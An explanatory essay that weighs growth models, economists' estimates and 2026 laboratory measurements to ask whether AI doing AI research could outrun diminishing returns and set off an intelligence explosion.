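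## Can AI that does AI research outrun diminishing returns?

In many fields, it takes more and more research to keep up the same rate of progress. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chipmakers kept up with Moore's law, but by the 2010s each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

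This doesn't mean progress has to slow down. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that it can even speed up, as long as the amount of research grows faster than its difficulty. For chips, an 18-fold rise over about four decades works out at roughly 14% more researchers for each doubling. The industry had to find and train those people. But if chips could do the research themselves, each doubling might supply twice as many researchers when only 14% more were needed.

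The mathematician I. J. Good made a more general version of this argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

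The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise alone, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first successor is 10% better, the next 5% better, the next 2.5% and so on, the improvements never add up to more than about 21% over the original. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks tend to appear in any fast-growing process, and that enormous increases in computing power have brought only steady gains in areas such as chess ratings and weather forecasts. The chess example depends on the choice of scale, since each equal step in rating multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. But Thorstad is right that Good gave no reason to expect the improvements to stay large.

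### A growth model with a threshold

Economists have a standard way to work out which effect wins. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the compute needed for a given level of ability. Charles Jones proposed the basic equation in 1995, for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which A improves, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that measures how productive they are. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, a team of fixed size improves A by the same percentage every year, and if β is above zero, that percentage falls.

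Now suppose that AI can do all the research. The number of AI researchers is then L = C × A, where C is the compute that runs them, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as the software improves, even with no new chips. If λ is smaller, growth slows even though AI is doing all the work. The table shows how many months each doubling of efficiency would take if the first took 12.

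| Doubling | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 3rd | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| 5th | 3 | 12 | 48 |

The right-hand column has no ceiling. Efficiency keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 41% longer than the last.

Different authors use the letter r for different quantities. Some use it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Others use it for λ/β, which Epoch AI calls the returns to research and explains as the number of times efficiency doubles when researchers double all the work done so far. Growth runs away when r is above 1 under either definition, but the values aren't interchangeable. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, r is 1.4 under the first definition and 2 under the second.

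One can estimate the returns to research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, did this for language models. In one analysis, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halved every 8 months. In another, the cost of running one halved about every 4 months. They settled on 6 months for both, or a fourfold improvement a year. If the number of researchers doubled each year, software efficiency would double twice for each doubling of researchers, a return of 2. If the number tripled, the return would be about 1.3. Eth and Davidson concluded that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, so AI that could do all the research would set off runaway progress.

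They measured effort by counting people, but developers have also been using far more compute for experiments. If that compute has grown faster than the staff, counting it would lower the estimated returns. Eth and Davidson also looked at algorithms outside AI and found that nearly half the types had hardly improved in decades, which is a reason not to assume that software can always get better.

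### How short can each cycle get?

The doublings in the left-hand column of the table get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 41 months. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that this infinity comes from treating improvement as continuous. Developers have to finish one system before it can help build the next. If that always takes at least a month, they can complete at most twelve cycles a year, and the total improvement from twelve finite steps is finite.

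A system can reach infinity in a finite time only if its improvement cycles shrink toward zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit, so the system never completes infinitely many. The size of each improvement matters little, because adding the same fixed amount every cycle is enough if the cycles shrink fast enough, and otherwise no finite improvement is enough.

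Ord doubts that the length of each improvement cycle can get close to zero. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and replacing today's chipmaking machines could take decades. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements early. Ord thinks it most plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over from people, settle into a steady exponential at machine speed, and finally level off.

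Progress could still be very fast. If AI made research ten times as quick, developers would make a decade's worth of progress every year, even with the same diminishing returns.

### Does research need more compute as well as more thought?

So far the model has treated thinking as the only input to research. But AI researchers also test their ideas by training models, and no amount of thinking adds chips to a data centre. Economists often combine two inputs with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which with equal shares is

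Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, all scaled to equal 1 today. If L grows while K stays fixed and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero, so Y can never rise above (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.2, that limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
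|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times the pace | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times | 4.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 3.0 times | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that estimates of ρ from the rest of the economy, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15, are too pessimistic for AI. Those estimates describe what happens when a factory hires more workers, but AI systems that do research could also become smarter and think faster. Better algorithms also let a lab run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, in which case a shortage of compute would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal later.

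A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that these get more expensive as models grow. Davidson answers that over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, making such experiments much rarer, yet software kept improving.

The historical data don't settle this. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses figures on staff, wages and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu estimated how much companies change their ratio of compute to staff when the relative price changes by 1%. A response of more than 1% means that the two inputs replace each other easily. The estimate was 2.58%, which would make an intelligence explosion plausible. But when they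 counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, the estimate was −0.10%. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

They had only 27 data points, and they had to assume that research compute was always one third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent nine times as much of its 2024 research compute on experiments as on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, either result could be wrong.

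Davidson's answer about large experiments also becomes weaker if the software seemed to improve because training runs grew. Anson Ho of Epoch AI describes a comparison between the transformer and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer reached the same result with about a sixth of the compute at 10^15 calculations, and with 1/26 at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 calculations gives a total gain of more than 20,000 times, most of it from the transformer and from Chinchilla's better balance between model size and amount of training text. A laboratory with the same ideas but no extra compute would have got very little of that gain. However, the exact figure is unreliable because the extension goes 100,000 times beyond the largest experiment.

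Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, and those gains may depend less on scale. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that developers looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With a fixed amount of compute, developers might have looked for and found different methods.

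The two camps' forecasts overlap. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance to a software explosion in which effective training compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware. Ho, who leans against an explosion, gives progress of that size about a 15% chance.

### The tasks that AI can't do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, from choosing a question to running equipment, and assumes that the slowest ones hold back the rest. Machines already do some of the tasks. Jones supposes that they account for a third of research spending, and that the bottlenecks are about as strong as an earlier study found in a typical scientific field. If machines then became infinitely good at everything they do, the pace of research could rise by at most

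1 / (⅔ × share of human tasks left)²

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |
| 99% | 22,500 times |

Infinitely intelligent AI would achieve little in the top rows because people would still have to do most of the work. AI speeds up research far more by taking over more tasks than by doing the same tasks better. The limits would also be lower if AI couldn't replace telescopes, centrifuges and other equipment. In the first row, a perfect AI that did only half of the machines' tasks would speed up research by 44%.

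Jones gives an example from economics. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take a lifetime by hand, and a computer does it in a minute. But economists' understanding of the economy doesn't grow hundreds of thousands of times faster than it used to, because they still have to find data, think of questions and argue about what the results mean.

AI research should be nearer the bottom of the table than most fields, since nearly all of it happens on computers. Its position depends on which tasks still need people. The laboratories began publishing figures on this in 2026.

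### What the laboratories measured in 2026

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI estimates that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). The agents mostly wrote code and ran experiments. They rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

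The agents were less reliable than this might suggest. Naam points out that on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without human help 86% of the time. If failures were independent, an agent would complete ten such tasks in a row without help only 22% of the time. A researcher who steps in after each failure avoids most of this problem, so agents can save a lot of time long before they can work alone.

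Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the company's own figures on how well its models do AI research. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a small program that trains an AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In another project, Claude agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. They recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two, while two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents' work cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

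A computer could score both of those tasks. To study judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a bad decision, and asked various models what to do next. A Claude model that could see how the work had turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5's. This shows that models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had chosen badly. Having one Claude model judge another is also risky, because models tend to overrate their own work.

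Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Naam notes that Anthropic's chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work but completing none of it autonomously.

AI's effect on research looks smaller when the measure is closer to actual progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer added 8 times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let people produce about 4 times as much. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not yet believe its research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Bottlenecks could explain the difference. If coding takes up half of a project's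 time and AI makes coding 8 times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic argues that it may not need AI with good research judgement, because breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude did everything except choose the direction, each researcher could direct far more work. Jones's table partly supports this, since AI that took over 90% of the human tasks could in principle speed up research enormously. But Jones assumes infinitely productive machines, and an AI researcher still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

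### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In a paper first released in July 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists tried to estimate how much an improvement in AI has to speed up research for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

They began with the returns to research, which were about 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. So developers had to double their effort with each doubling of efficiency to keep the same pace. Across past models, doubling either compute or the efficiency with which developers use it has added about 4.5 points to the ECI. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make research roughly twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

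The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers' productivity. If AI has since made research 4 times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, productivity has risen 9% for each point. AI would have had to make research roughly 10 times as productive to reach the threshold.

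A different estimate of software progress can reverse this conclusion. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold. If research effort still triples each year, tenfold progress would raise the returns to about 2.1.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Gain needed per ECI point | If AI has made research 4 times as productive (9% per point) | If AI has made research twice as productive (4% per point) |
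|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 10 times | 7% | Strong enough | Too weak |

Anthropic's August statement makes the last column more likely than the one before it. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of the nine, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

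An acceleration could also start and then fade. Suppose training a model takes two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one 52 times as efficient but can't improve the other. Training then costs about half as much, and further work on the first process would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts because AI helps most where results are easy to check. For the same reason, AI could rapidly get better at improving AI software without getting much better at most other work.

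They also describe a slower loop, in which better AI earns more and companies can spend the income on more chips and data. Compute is fixed in the software models, but in this loop it can grow. Companies still have to wait for data centres, and local opposition stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

Naam is more pessimistic than the economists. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the economists' main figures, it would have to be stronger by a factor of less than 2. That factor rises to about 3.5 if AI has only doubled the productivity of research. Naam calls his estimate tentative and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

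### A million copies of one researcher

Many arguments for an explosion assume a company will run millions of AI researchers at once. Naam thinks this would help much less than people expect. Extra agents get through a list of separate problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, they do little to help a group solve harder problems. Similarly, by OpenAI's figures, its token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose by only about 60%. If that relationship held generally, doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times the tokens.

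Tokens are a poor measure of research labour, though. An agent may use them to think longer about each experiment, and a well-chosen experiment counts the same as a careless one. The number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them.

A more basic problem for Naam is that small gains from extra researchers don't by themselves rule out a runaway. In the growth model, those gains correspond to a low λ. Economists can't observe β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, so they infer it from the same history. If extra researchers always contributed little and software still improved as fast as it did, ideas can't have been getting harder to find very quickly. A low λ therefore implies a low β, and the returns to research, λ/β, stay the same.

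However, a low λ would make the runaway much slower. Suppose the returns are 2 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the second doubling takes 8.5 months, as in the left-hand column of the earlier table. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.05, the second doubling takes 11.6 months, and efficiency in the model takes 29 years to reach infinity instead of three and a half.

Naam's case is stronger if copies of one AI model add less than the same number of people would, because then the historical returns would overstate what AI researchers can do. There is good reason to expect this, since people have different educations, while copies of a model tend to have the same ideas and miss the same things. If each copy has an independent one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, 1,000 copies have a 63% chance of solving it. But if they all share a blind spot that hides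 the solution, even a million copies won't find it. Naam adds that if total research output grows only with the logarithm of the number of researchers, the loop must eventually slow down for any β above zero.

Ord offers a reply that would apply here. In the standard model, developers use better software only to run more copies of an AI, but they can also use it to build a more intelligent one. The model therefore gives something like a lower limit on how fast AI could improve, provided AI can do all the research. Naam accepts that smarter agents would matter more than extra ones, but he expects training and longer thinking to have steeply diminishing returns too. He therefore thinks runaway improvement would need new conceptual breakthroughs.

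In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects AI to speed up research without causing runaway progress. He thinks friction will reduce the gains from each round of self-improvement. Agents are good at raising a single score, but building a leading model means improving many things at once without damaging any of them. A researcher may manage three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. People will also continue to decide which of a company's projects get the chips.

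Lambert also predicted that it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 agents at one problem. OpenAI then used about that many for its Navier–Stokes proof. But 1,000 might have been enough, and those agents could check their steps with a proof checker. An agent with a new idea for pretraining may have to wait months for a training run to test it, and 10,000 agents with such ideas would all need the same chips.
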